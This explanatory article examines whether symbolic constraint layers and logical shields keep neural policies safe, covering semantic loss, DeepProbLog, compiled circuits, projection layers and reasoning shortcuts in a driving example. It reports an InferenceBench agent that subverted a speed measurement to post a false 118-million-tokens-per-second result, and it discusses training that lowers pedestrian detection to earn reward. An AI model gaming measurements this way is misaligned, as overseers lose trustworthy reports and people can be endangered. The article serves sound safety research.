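# Do symbolic constraint layers hold up under optimization pressure on neural policies?

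## What is a symbolic constraint layer, and what does it promise?

A symbolic constraint layer is a part of a neural network that enforces a logical formula on the network's outputs, given the facts the network has predicted. People write the formula, and the rest of the network learns from data. The technique belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, a field that combines neural networks, which handle raw input such as images well, with symbolic logic, which derives conclusions from stated premises.

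The field's stock example is a car that must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take it from a dataset of dashboard-camera images and write the rule as

pedestrian ∨ red light ⇔ stop

where ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "exactly when". *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses a weaker version with a one-way arrow, from hazard to stopping, which leaves the car free to stop on an empty road as well.

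### The parts of the system

The rule refers to facts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", called concepts, but a camera image is only a grid of coloured pixels. A learned network called the concept extractor turns this raw input into a probability that each concept holds. The inference layer then applies fixed logic to the predicted concepts to derive the permitted outputs.

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian in one image. The car may go only if neither is present. If the inference layer treats the two concepts as independent, the probability of "go" is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and the probability of "stop" is 0.92. If the extractor had assigned the red light a probability of 1, the probability of "go" would have been exactly zero.

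Grounding is the link between a symbol in the rule and what it stands for in the world. In the program, "pedestrian" is only a name for one of the extractor's output numbers. The grounding is good if that number rises when there are people on the road and stays low when there are none. The formula doesn't ensure this, and it would be evaluated in the same way if somebody swapped the names of two outputs.

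Any grounding comes from training. Training images are usually labeled only with the correct action, stop or go, because annotating every concept, such as pedestrians and lights, by hand is expensive. Gradient training computes how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the error on those labels, then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because the inference layer is ordinary arithmetic, this computation continues through it to the extractor. In the image above, a small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times as much, while a small increase in the pedestrian probability raises it by 0.1 times as much. Since the label is "stop", either change reduces the error, and nothing in the label indicates why the car should stop.

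A car can also learn by practice, which is the subject of reinforcement learning. Here the network that chooses actions is the policy: for each situation it gives every available action a probability. After each step the policy receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to what they want, such as distance covered. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

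where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call a logical component that blocks or down-weights a policy's unsafe actions a shield.

### Why people want one

The first attraction is validity by construction. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gives the example of software that recommends combinations of medicines. It must never combine two drugs with a known contraindication, and a single violation makes the recommendation unusable, however accurate the software is on average. Ordinary neural networks do not guarantee this. In one of the paper's tests, finding a path across a 30 × 30 map from the computer game Warcraft, methods that only approximate the logic produced a valid path less than 7% of the time. The paper's layer, which moves each prediction to a nearby one that satisfies the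 rules, produced a valid path every time.

An agent that scores highly does not necessarily behave safely either. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues defined 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and tested the best agents then available against them. The agents violated most of the properties, and adding a shield made them safer.

Only a hard constraint guarantees that the rule holds, because it makes rule-breaking outputs impossible by construction. A soft constraint only penalises rule-breaking during training, so a network that has learned to avoid the penalty on its training images may still break the rule on a new one.

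A symbolic constraint layer also lets the people who run the system audit its decisions and read and edit its rules. If the car stops for no visible reason, an investigator can look up which concept had a high probability at that moment. Marconato and colleagues describe a second rule under which a car in an emergency may proceed as long as no pedestrian is on the street. An engineer could add that rule and keep the old extractor.

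Of these benefits, auditing and editing are worth little unless "pedestrian" actually tracks pedestrians. Otherwise, the investigator reads a false explanation and the engineer's new exception applies to the wrong scenes. Validity holds however bad the grounding is, and Marconato and colleagues write that it "does not depend on the concepts predicted by the model". This independence is a strength of the method, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

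### Where the idea came from

Present designs come from two lines of research. One began in formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. Researchers there found how to generate a small supervisory program from a written specification and attach it to a larger system that nobody could verify as a whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to learning agents.

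Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Once open, the inflow valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, during which up to six litres may come in and possibly none go out. The shield they computed therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. A shield can be computed without knowing how the learner works inside, but it does require a rough model of how the tank behaves. Alshiekh and colleagues name this requirement as the main downside of their approach.

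The second line is neuro-symbolic prediction, in which logic helps a network label its input correctly. Its best-known system, DeepProbLog (2018), is a programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of basic facts and logical rules derive the consequences.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. They objected that earlier shields often assumed perfect sensors and classified every action as either safe or unsafe. In their version, a neural network estimates how likely each fact is, and the logic uses those estimates to compute the probability that an action is safe. If the probability of an obstacle ahead is 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, then accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the shield makes the policy correspondingly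 less likely to accelerate.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reports that shields have so far seen limited use in reinforcement learning, largely because it takes a lot of work to build the models and connect them to standard software. Even with the paper's new toolkit, the user has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into the symbols of the shield's model.

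### Obeying the rule and being safe

That translation step is easy to overlook because it takes no effort in many experiments. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent received only the pixels on the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator's internal state. The shield's facts were therefore true by definition, and the agent never broke the safety rules. A shield for a car on a public road can't get its facts this way, because there is no simulator to read them from.

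Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses at night, and the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.03 and "red light" 0.01. The inference layer then gives "go" a probability of 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.96, and the car drives on. Only the extractor has malfunctioned, and an automatic check of the predicted concepts against the action would find no violation.

Let K be the rule, *y* the action, *c* the network's concept predictions (treated as yes-or-no values), and *g* the true values of those concepts. A hard constraint layer guarantees that *c* and *y* together satisfy K, but safety requires that *g* and *y* together satisfy K.

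*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds the same contrast into its definitions. A perfect-perception shield maps the true state of the world to a set of allowed actions, while an imperfect-perception shield has access only to the history of past actions and observations. Relating that history to the true state requires the probability of each observation in each state, which must be estimated from a finite amount of labelled data.

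The guarantee is still useful. Whenever *c* equals *g*, obeying the rule over symbols means obeying it in the world, so the car cannot break the rule in more situations than it misreads. It is therefore worth knowing that the extractor misreads, say, one image in ten thousand. But that rate was measured on a particular network and a particular set of images. Further training can alter both the extractor and the policy, and Scarbro and Mangal note that a different policy takes the system into different states from those in which the engineers collected their data. Training does not make these changes at random, and each time it is an open question whether the measured error rate still applies afterward.

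### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is the tendency of training to find any parameter setting that raises the objective, whether or not the designers intended it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if an optimizer keeps whatever scores well, behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring becomes more common, even if the optimizer has no representation of the flaw.

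In *InferenceBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents try to make a language model run faster, one agent submitted a server with a reported speed of 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second. Judging by the logs, the agent had subverted the measurement and the model was no faster than before. The server still passed the test's safeguard, a quality check of 500 questions, with 122 correct answers. The threshold was 121.6, or 95% of the baseline score of 128.

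A flawed measure does not always lead to this. Wahi observes that if a score is too high by the same amount for every output, it still ranks the outputs correctly, and optimizing it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour some behaviour that the optimizer can reach.

A constraint layer prevents a network from raising its objective by breaking the rule over the predicted concepts. The network can still raise it through any change to the concepts themselves, and in many designs the extractor that produces them is also being trained. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, note that much of the field has implicitly assumed that constraints would be enough to give concepts their intended meanings. They show that even when a network satisfies every constraint, its concepts can still have several possible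 meanings.

There are four ways in which a car can satisfy its rule on paper and still endanger someone:

1. It may misread the concepts, as in the case from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) of a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights, stops correctly every time, and becomes dangerous once somebody reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights.
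2. Reward may reshape the concepts: if the reward gradient reaches the extractor, as the design of Yang and colleagues permits, training can lower the predicted probability of a pedestrian because the car then drives on and earns more.
3. The detector may simply err, through darkness, a dirty lens or an attacker's tampering, although its concepts have the right meanings and no reward has distorted them.
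4. The rule may omit something, so that a car which reads every pedestrian and every red light correctly, and stops for all of them, still hits a cyclist.

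## How is a logical rule built into a neural network?

Engineers can put a rule into a network's training objective, which gives a soft constraint, or into its output stage, which can give a hard one. A soft constraint adds no computation after training.

### A penalty during training: the semantic loss

Suppose a network has one output for "go" and one for "stop", and the rule is that exactly one must be true. For some image, the network gives "go" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" a probability of 0.7. If the outputs are independent, the probability of "go" alone is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the probability of "stop" alone is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The remaining 0.54 is the probability of breaking the rule, either with both true (0.42) or with neither true (0.12).

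The valid mass, meaning the total probability of the permitted combinations, is therefore 0.46. The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the valid mass, here −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. It is zero when all the probability lies on permitted combinations, and it grows without limit as the valid mass approaches zero. For a network that predicts concepts *c* from an image *x* with a known label *y*, Marconato and colleagues write it as

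SL = −log Σ_c 1{(c, y) satisfies K} · p(c | x),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises the ordinary error on the labels plus μ times the semantic loss, where μ is a weight that the designers choose.

If *g* and *s* are the probabilities of "go" and "stop", the valid mass is g + s − 2gs. It changes at the rate 1 − 2s = −0.4 as *g* rises and at the rate 1 − 2g = −0.2 as *s* rises. A training step on this penalty alone therefore lowers both probabilities, and "go" falls faster. Once *g* drops below 0.5, the rate for *s* becomes positive, so "stop" starts to climb, and training ends with its probability near 1. This happens without any label, and with the starting values swapped, the same penalty would have led to "go".

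When the outputs are independent, the penalty also favours certainty. The probability of satisfying the rule reaches 1 only when one output is 1 and the other is 0, so a network that gives each action a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, even when those probabilities are justified.

Like any soft constraint, the semantic loss does not guarantee that a network will obey the rule on a new input. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, measured how much it helps. When the task was to mark the lowest-weight route across a 12 × 12 Warcraft map, an ordinary network produced a connected path on 56.9% of the test maps, and adding the semantic loss raised this only to 61.2%. On a much smaller task, finding the shortest path in a 4 × 4 grid with some links missing, the semantic loss raised the share of valid answers from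 7.0% to 75.2%.

### Adding up the possible facts: DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog leaves the logic in place after training. Its inference layer computes the probability of each action by going through every combination of concepts and adding up those that fit. For the earlier image, with a pedestrian at 0.2 and a red light at 0.9, the combinations are these:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Action under the rule |
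|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.92, as before. In general,

p(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1{(c, y) satisfies K} · p(c | x),

where Z makes the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1. In the table Z is already 1, because each row permits exactly one action. Under the weaker one-way rule, an empty road would permit both actions, the sums would come to 1.00 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go", and Z would be 1.08.

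Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the correct action. The same sum appears in the semantic loss, and Marconato and colleagues report that both methods, when trained to the optimum, yield concept extractors that comply with the rule. DeepProbLog still applies the rule at inference, while a network trained with the semantic loss does not.

For every input, DeepProbLog guarantees that an action gets probability zero if it contradicts every combination of concepts that the extractor gives nonzero probability. This guarantee is weaker when the extractor is uncertain. Suppose it gives a pedestrian 0.4 and a red light 0.4. The most probable combination is that neither is present, at 0.36, but the other three total 0.64, so the car stops. An investigator who rounds each concept to yes or no will read "no pedestrian, no red light, stop", which breaks the two-way rule. Other designs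 first select the most probable combination and derive the action from it, so here they would let the car go. Marconato and colleagues point out that all the main designs agree with ordinary logic when the extractor is certain, but can disagree with one another when it isn't.

One of those other designs, abductive learning, also trains differently. It works backwards from the label to the combinations of concepts that would justify it, and uses the one closest to the extractor's output as the training target. If the label is "stop" and the extractor outputs "neither", then "pedestrian only" and "red light only" are equally close, and the rule doesn't favor either. Training can therefore settle on the wrong concept without losing accuracy.

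### Compiling the rule into a circuit

The table for two concepts has four rows. With twenty concepts it would have more than a million, and with one concept for each square of the Warcraft map it would have 2¹⁴⁴. Both DeepProbLog and the semantic loss need the sum over these rows for every training image.

Often there is a shortcut. The car has to stop if there is a red light, or if there is no red light but there is a pedestrian, so the probability of "stop" is

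0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

With twenty hazards, the same nesting takes about twenty additions and twenty multiplications. Knowledge compilation automates the search for such shortcuts. Once, before training, a program rewrites the formula as a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that takes the extractor's probabilities as inputs.

For the circuit to give the right answer, each addition must combine alternatives that exclude one another, or some cases would be counted twice. For example, it can add "red light" and "pedestrian but no red light", but not "red light" and "pedestrian", because those can both be true. Each multiplication must combine parts that share no variables. A circuit that meets these conditions computes the whole sum in one pass, in time proportional to its size.

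The circuit's size can still grow exponentially. Suppose a rule requires each of twenty sensors to agree with its backup. A circuit that checks one pair at a time stays small, because the readings of a pair that agrees don't affect the pairs after it. A circuit that branches on all twenty sensors before the backups needs a separate branch for each of the 2²⁰ patterns, since each pattern requires different backup readings. A good order exists here, and a compiler may find it, but for some other formulas every order leads to exponential growth. The general problem, weighted model counting, is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method is fast on every formula.

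Paths on a map are a hard case, because whether a square can belong to the path depends on how all the squares decided so far connect. Ahmed and colleagues report a size of 10¹⁰ for their compiled circuit for the 12 × 12 map. Being able to edit the rule is one of the advantages people hope for from these systems. Each edit requires compiling the rule again, and a small change to its text may produce a much larger circuit.

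### Removing the forbidden answers: Semantic Probabilistic Layers

A Semantic Probabilistic Layer replaces the last layer of a network. It multiplies the network's probability for each complete output by 1 if the output obeys the rule and by 0 if it doesn't, then divides by what is left:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c_K(x, y) / Z(x).

Here *q* is the distribution the network has learned, c_K is the compiled rule, and Z(x) is the valid mass. In the go-and-stop example, the probabilities of "both" and "neither" drop to zero, "go" becomes 0.18 / 0.46 = 0.39, and "stop" becomes 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61.

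Ahmed and colleagues make *q* a circuit too, and the network sets its parameters for each input. The layer can then represent outputs that depend on one another, for example by mixing several independent distributions. If the two circuits split up the variables in compatible ways, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

The layer guarantees a connected path for every input, even a photograph that isn't a map, but the path may not be the right one. On the Warcraft maps, all the layer's paths were valid, and 78.2% exactly matched the labelled minimum-weight path, compared with 59.4% with the semantic loss. The layer did slightly worse on individual squares, with 96.3% correct compared with 97.7%. A network can label nearly every square correctly and still leave a gap in the path, so a high score per square is little evidence that the path is valid.

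Renormalising can also hide a conflict between the network and the rule. Suppose the network gives "go" and "stop" a probability of 0.99 each. It then puts 98% of the probability on doing both at once, which the rule forbids, and leaves a valid mass Z of only about 0.02. After renormalising, each action has a probability of 0.5, which looks like ordinary indecision. Anyone who monitors only the final output will miss the conflict, but the layer already computes Z, so an operator could record it.

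### Degrees of truth: fuzzy logic and CCN+

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum over combinations by treating each number between 0 and 1 as a degree of truth and replacing "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. In the product version, "a and b" is ab, "a or b" is a + b − ab, and "not a" is 1 − a. Logic Tensor Networks, the best-known system of this kind, train the extractor to make the whole rule as true as possible. The amount of computation depends on the length of the formula, so there is no need to compile a circuit.

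The drawback is that the result depends on the rule's wording. With "go" at 0.6 and "stop" at 0.7, "go and not stop, or stop and not go" has a truth value of 0.41, while the logically equivalent "go or stop, and not both" has a truth value of 0.51. The actual probability that exactly one holds is 0.46. The gradients also differ, so two engineers who word the same rule differently will train different networks.

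Some fuzzy rules can also be fully satisfied by values that don't correspond to any true-or-false answer. In the Łukasiewicz version of fuzzy logic, "a or b" is a + b, capped at 1, and "a and b" is a + b − 1, but never less than 0. If the rule is "go or stop, and not-go or not-stop" and both outputs are 0.5, each half of the rule comes to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The whole rule then has a truth value of 1, so training has nothing left to improve. But rounding the outputs makes the car do both or neither, which violates the rule. This can happen because fuzzy arithmetic has to match ordinary logic only where every value is 0 or 1. Between those points the formula can take any value, including the maximum. The product version doesn't fail on this rule, because its "or" is a + b − ab, which reaches 1 only if *a* or *b* does.

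Logic Tensor Networks use the rule when they make a prediction, but Marconato and colleagues note that these networks may still output something inconsistent if the most likely concepts violate the rule. CCN+, which Giunchiglia and colleagues published in 2024, prevents this with an output layer that applies inference rules to the fuzzy values. An earlier network from the same line of work has the simplest version of this layer. If every cat and every dog is an animal, the layer sets "animal" to the largest of the values for "cat", "dog" and "animal". If the network gives "cat" 0.8 and "animal" 0.3, the layer raises "animal" to 0.8. As long as the labels share the same threshold, the network can't report a cat that isn't an animal for any input.

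Layers with the same guarantee can differ considerably in accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared their Semantic Probabilistic Layer with that earlier network on twelve classification datasets. Both always obeyed the class hierarchy, but the Semantic Probabilistic Layer got the whole answer right significantly more often on eleven of them.

CCN+ did less well in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026), which used randomly generated rules and data that obey them. With two clauses per output, an ordinary network broke the rules in 10.5% of its answers. Correcting them with CCN+ raised accuracy by about one percentage point, while an exact solver that looked for the nearest permitted answer raised it by 3.9 points. With four clauses per output, CCN+ lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while the solver raised it by 1.6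 points. Buleshnyi and colleagues think the likely reason is that CCN+ repairs values locally, so it can move to a permitted answer that is far from the best one.

The most accurate model in these tests had no access to the rules. It predicted the outputs one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones. At two clauses per output, it gained 7.5 points and broke the rules in 1.1% of cases. When plenty of data obey a rule, a sufficiently flexible network can evidently learn most of the rule by itself. The case for a hard layer then depends on how much the remaining violations matter, which is a great deal for drug combinations but very little for many other uses.

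### Rules about quantities

Many constraints concern numbers, such as a top speed or a range for a dose. These are usually enforced by projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. If the limit is 13 metres per second and the network outputs 17, the layer returns 13. With many constraints on many quantities, the layer has to solve an optimisation problem for each input to find the nearest permitted point. Training usually runs through the layer as well, which creates further difficulties when the network is a reward-trained policy.

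Recent layers differ mainly in which shapes of permitted region they can handle. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex regions, where a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the region. It describes the region as the overlap of two simpler sets, such as a plane and a box, and alternates between them, since projecting onto either takes only a short formula. The steps converge on the nearest permitted point. After any finite number of steps, the output satisfies the equations exactly and the inequalities approximately. On test problems with up to 1,000 variables, the remaining violations were well below the paper's tolerance of 0.001.

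A layer that requires convex constraints cannot enforce some of the most important safety rules. A vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of those two routes goes through the obstacle. When Grontas and colleagues planned routes for fleets of vehicles, their layer enforced limits on position, speed and acceleration, but they left collision avoidance for future work.

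Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) present *HardNet++*, a layer that handles curved and non-convex constraints. It replaces each constraint with a straight-line approximation at the current point, takes a limited step towards satisfying it, and repeats. They prove that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, provided that the constraints are smooth enough and the layer cannot get stuck at a point where no small step would help. In a test with a simulated wheeled robot and 500 steps per prediction, the errors in the equations of motion averaged 0.0013 but reached 0.058 in the worst case. An older method, DC3, satisfied those equations exactly but violated the obstacle constraint by up to 0.066, compared with 0.006 for HardNet++. Neither method enforces hard constraints in the strict sense of making violations impossible.

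If all the constraints are linear inequalities, a layer can enforce them exactly. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the corners and edges of a flat-sided region are where some of the constraints hold with equality. Its layer goes through the possible subsets of constraints and moves the network's output to the place where each subset holds with equality. It then discards the results that break another constraint and keeps the one nearest the original output. This finds a permitted output whenever one exists, for any input and any number of constraints. An earlier layer, HardNet, could give a result outside the region when there were more constraints than outputs.

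The number of subsets can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for *m* constraints. With five outputs and twenty constraints, there are 21,699 to try. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the layer took about 1.3 seconds for 1,000 test cases, compared with about a millisecond for a plain network and 26 seconds for a conventional solver. They also warn that the guarantee covers only the specified constraints, and doesn't ensure that the list is complete or that the model of the system behind it is accurate.

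*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) uses rules of the form "if the input is like this, the output must lie in this region or in that one". In the paper's example, the permitted outputs are those from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 10, and the network proposes 4.5. Filling the gap to make the region convex would permit everything from 0 to 10, including 4.5. Pal and Li avoid this by adding the distance from the proposal as an extra dimension before they fill the gap. The nearest points in the two ranges are 3, at distance 1.5, and 7, at distance 2.5. In the filled-in shape, the lowest possible distance rises in a straight line between 3 and 7, so the minimum lies at 3, which is a permitted output.

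This picture also shows why the guarantee depends on the solver. If the network had proposed 5, then 3, 7 and every point on the line between them would be at distance 2. A solver that returns corners of the shape gives 3 or 7, but one that stops in the middle of the line may return 5, which the rule forbids.

The exact method also has to consider every way of choosing one region from each active rule, so ten active rules with two options each produce 1,024 combinations. A version that needs less computation handles each rule separately but loses the guarantee. If the active rules contradict one another, no output satisfies them all, and the layer passes on the network's output unchanged. This happened in a test on classifying blood cells, where noisy rules linked certain genes to certain cell types. Pal and Li left those cells out when they calculated how often the layer satisfied the rules.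 The "if" part of these rules referred to gene measurements already in the input, whereas a rule that begins "if a pedestrian is present" would first need an extractor to find the pedestrian.

### Valid outputs that are still wrong

Moving an output that breaks a rule to the nearest permitted point puts it on the boundary of what the rule allows. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, studied this effect in networks that generate artificial data. In a taxi trip record, for example, the drop-off must come after the pick-up. A layer that moves each violation to the boundary makes every record valid, but the corrected trips last almost no time.

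Upreti and Belle compared the gaps in the generated data, such as trip durations, with the gaps in real data, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. On three chemistry datasets the clamping layer scored between 0.999 and 1.000, although every sample was valid and the usual statistics for each quantity looked normal. On the taxi data, where one constraint was easier, it scored 0.57. They connect the failure to how small the real gap is relative to the two quantities it separates. In one chemistry dataset, two energies that must be in the right order differ by about a hundred-thousandth of their usual variation.

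A fuzzy penalty did not solve the problem. It produces a useful gradient only for samples already close to the boundary, and hardly any are when the gap is so small. On that dataset, the penalty put 58% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 49% for a generator without the rule.

Upreti and Belle have the network output the smaller quantity and a positive increment, then add them to get the larger quantity. This guarantees the right order and lets the network learn the size of the gap. The score fell to between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four datasets. The method did worse than clamping on most tasks where the gaps were large or took only a few distinct values, so they choose between the two methods for each variable.

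The clamping layer did the most damage when it was active during training. Because the layer makes samples on the wrong side of the boundary valid, training puts little pressure on the generator to get the gap right, and nearly all of its samples ended up on the boundary.

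## How can a network obey a rule while misreading its terms?

When the only training labels are "stop" and "go", misreading a concept increases the training loss only if it changes the action. The car that classifies pedestrians as red lights matches every label, so gradient training has no error left to reduce. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives correct, rule-abiding outputs while assigning concepts the wrong meaning.

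### Shortcuts as maps from true to reported concepts

As before, let *g* be the true values of the concepts in a scene and *c* the values that the extractor reports. If we ignore the pixels and record only which *c* the network reports for each *g*, we get a map α from true concepts to reported ones. A perfect extractor has the identity map, α(g) = g. Let β(c) be the action that the rule assigns to the combination *c*. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and

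β(α(g)) = β(g) for every *g* that occurs in training.

If the extractor outputs probabilities, α(g) is the average of its outputs over all images whose true concepts are *g*. A shortcut is deterministic if α maps each *g* to a single *c* with probability 1.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* counts the deterministic solutions by checking every map in turn:

N = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every *g* in training}.

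The sum runs over every map the extractor can learn. The identity always passes, so N is at least 1, and the number of shortcuts is N − 1.

Suppose a network has to learn to read handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, where each digit on the left is a picture. Marconato and colleagues point out that it could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Both sums are still correct, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings of these four pictures fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

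### Counting the maps for the driving rule

The two-way driving rule has two concepts, so there are four possible scenes and 4⁴ = 256 maps from scenes to reports. Suppose all four scenes occur in training. The empty road is labeled "go", and the rule gives "go" only if the extractor reports neither hazard, so only one report fits that label. Each of the other three scenes is labeled "stop", and three different reports lead to "stop". Therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit every label, but only one of them is intended.

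*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the general formula for the number of maps when every concept combination occurs in training. The number is the product of S_y^S_y over all labels *y*, where S_y is the number of concept combinations that lead to *y*. Here that is 3³ × 1¹ = 27.

The table shows the intended map, two of the 26 shortcuts, and a fourth map that fails on one scene:

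| True scene | Intended | Swapped | Every hazard is a red light | Pedestrians never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | red light only | pedestrian only | red light only | red light only |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian only | red light only | red light only | neither |
| both | both | both | red light only | red light only |

Now suppose that the pedestrian detector's output depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the red-light detector's only on whether there is a red light. The empty road forces each detector to output "no" when what it detects is absent. The scene with only a red light forces the red-light detector to output "yes" when there is a red light, and the scene with only a pedestrian does the same for the pedestrian detector, so only the intended map remains.

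This depends on one kind of scene, a pedestrian without a red light. If training never includes that scene, the red light is enough to explain the label whenever a pedestrian appears, so the pedestrian output doesn't have to be "yes". Two maps then fit the training data, including the one in the last column of the table. A car with that map has a perfect training record but drives on when somebody crosses at a green light.

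The number of maps that fit grows quickly with the number of concepts. If the driving rule also involves a green light, so that the car may go only if the light is green and there is no hazard, one of the eight combinations leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop". If the extractor is unrestricted and all eight occur in training, 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit. For deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, the count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained a small network on that task without concept labels, and it learned a shortcut.

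A count of 27 means that 27 maps fit the labels equally well, so the labels alone cannot single out the intended one. It does not mean that training finds the intended map one time in 27, because networks learn some maps much more easily than others and the formula counts them all equally. How often networks learn a wrong map has to be measured experimentally.

### What determines the count

Four things appear in the formula: the knowledge, the training data, the training objective and the class of maps that the extractor can learn.

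The knowledge determines how many readings lead to the same label. Marconato and colleagues compare two tasks with two yes-or-no concepts, *a* and *b*, written as 1 or 0. If the label is 2a + b, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label has only one reading. If the label is "a or b", three combinations share a label, as in the driving rule. With all four combinations in training, one map fits the first task and 27 fit the second. Safety rules tend to resemble the second task because they usually list many dangers that call for the same response.

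More varied data can rule out many misreadings. In the digit example, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 reduces the 60 possible readings to one, because the first sum fixes the 5, which then fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2. But data cannot always rule out misreadings. All 27 maps for the driving rule fit even when the training set contains every possible scene, so a million more images of the same four scenes would not eliminate any of them.

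The training objective determines which of the remaining maps are optimal. If training also requires a second network to reconstruct the scene from the reported concepts, the map that reports every hazard as a red light fails, because "red light" doesn't indicate whether the scene contains a light, a person or both. Only maps that keep the scenes distinct are still optimal, which leaves 3! = 6 for the driving rule. These include the swapped map, since consistently exchanging two names loses no information.

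The maps a network can learn depend on how its extractor is built. Restricting each detector to its own fact reduced 27 maps to one, but this restriction is harder to enforce when several facts appear in the same image. In the digit tasks, each digit is a separate picture, so a designer can run the same reader on each one. A dashboard camera captures the pedestrian and the traffic light together, and a network that sees the whole image can let either of them influence either output. Even if every detector responds to exactly one fact, the swapped map still fits unless something determines which fact belongs to which detector.

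### Why label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

By definition, a shortcut produces the same labels as the intended map on every combination in the training data. If the test images contain the same combinations, test accuracy will also be the same, so a larger test set or a stricter accuracy threshold won't detect the shortcut.

This may not matter as long as the rule and the mix of scenes stay the same. Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts are harmless if the system only needs to produce accurate, valid labels. All 27 maps give correct driving decisions under the original rule. Problems start when someone uses the concepts for another purpose, as when an engineer adds the emergency rule, under which the car may proceed if there is no pedestrian. With that rule, 15 of the 27 maps would let the car drive on in at least one scene that contains a pedestrian, and only four would give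 the right decision in every emergency.

Formal verification can fail in the same way. Suppose engineers try to prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. Since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, they have to use a trained extractor's definition in the proof. If the extractor has learned a shortcut, the proof can be valid but apply to the wrong objects. Further training can also spread the error. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, a car confuses pedestrians with red lights. When engineers retrain it on a new rule about stop signs, it may learn to treat stop signs as red lights too.

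Accuracy drops when the test data contain a combination missing from training, such as the pedestrian at a green light. A test set with such scenes would expose the map that never reports pedestrians, but whoever builds the test set has to know which scenes are missing. Checking the concepts directly requires the expensive concept labels that training on actions alone was meant to avoid.

### When correct labels do imply correct concepts

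Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, any network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts, a property called identifiability. For the systems the proof covers, eliminating the deterministic shortcuts therefore also eliminates those in which the extractor is uncertain.

The theorem has several assumptions, which Marconato and colleagues set out, and a real car could violate most of them:

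- The true concepts must contain everything that determines the label. If the human driver sometimes stopped for a cyclist and the rule has no concept for cyclists, this is false.
- Every image must have one correct reading, which rules out a shape in the fog that may or may not be a person.
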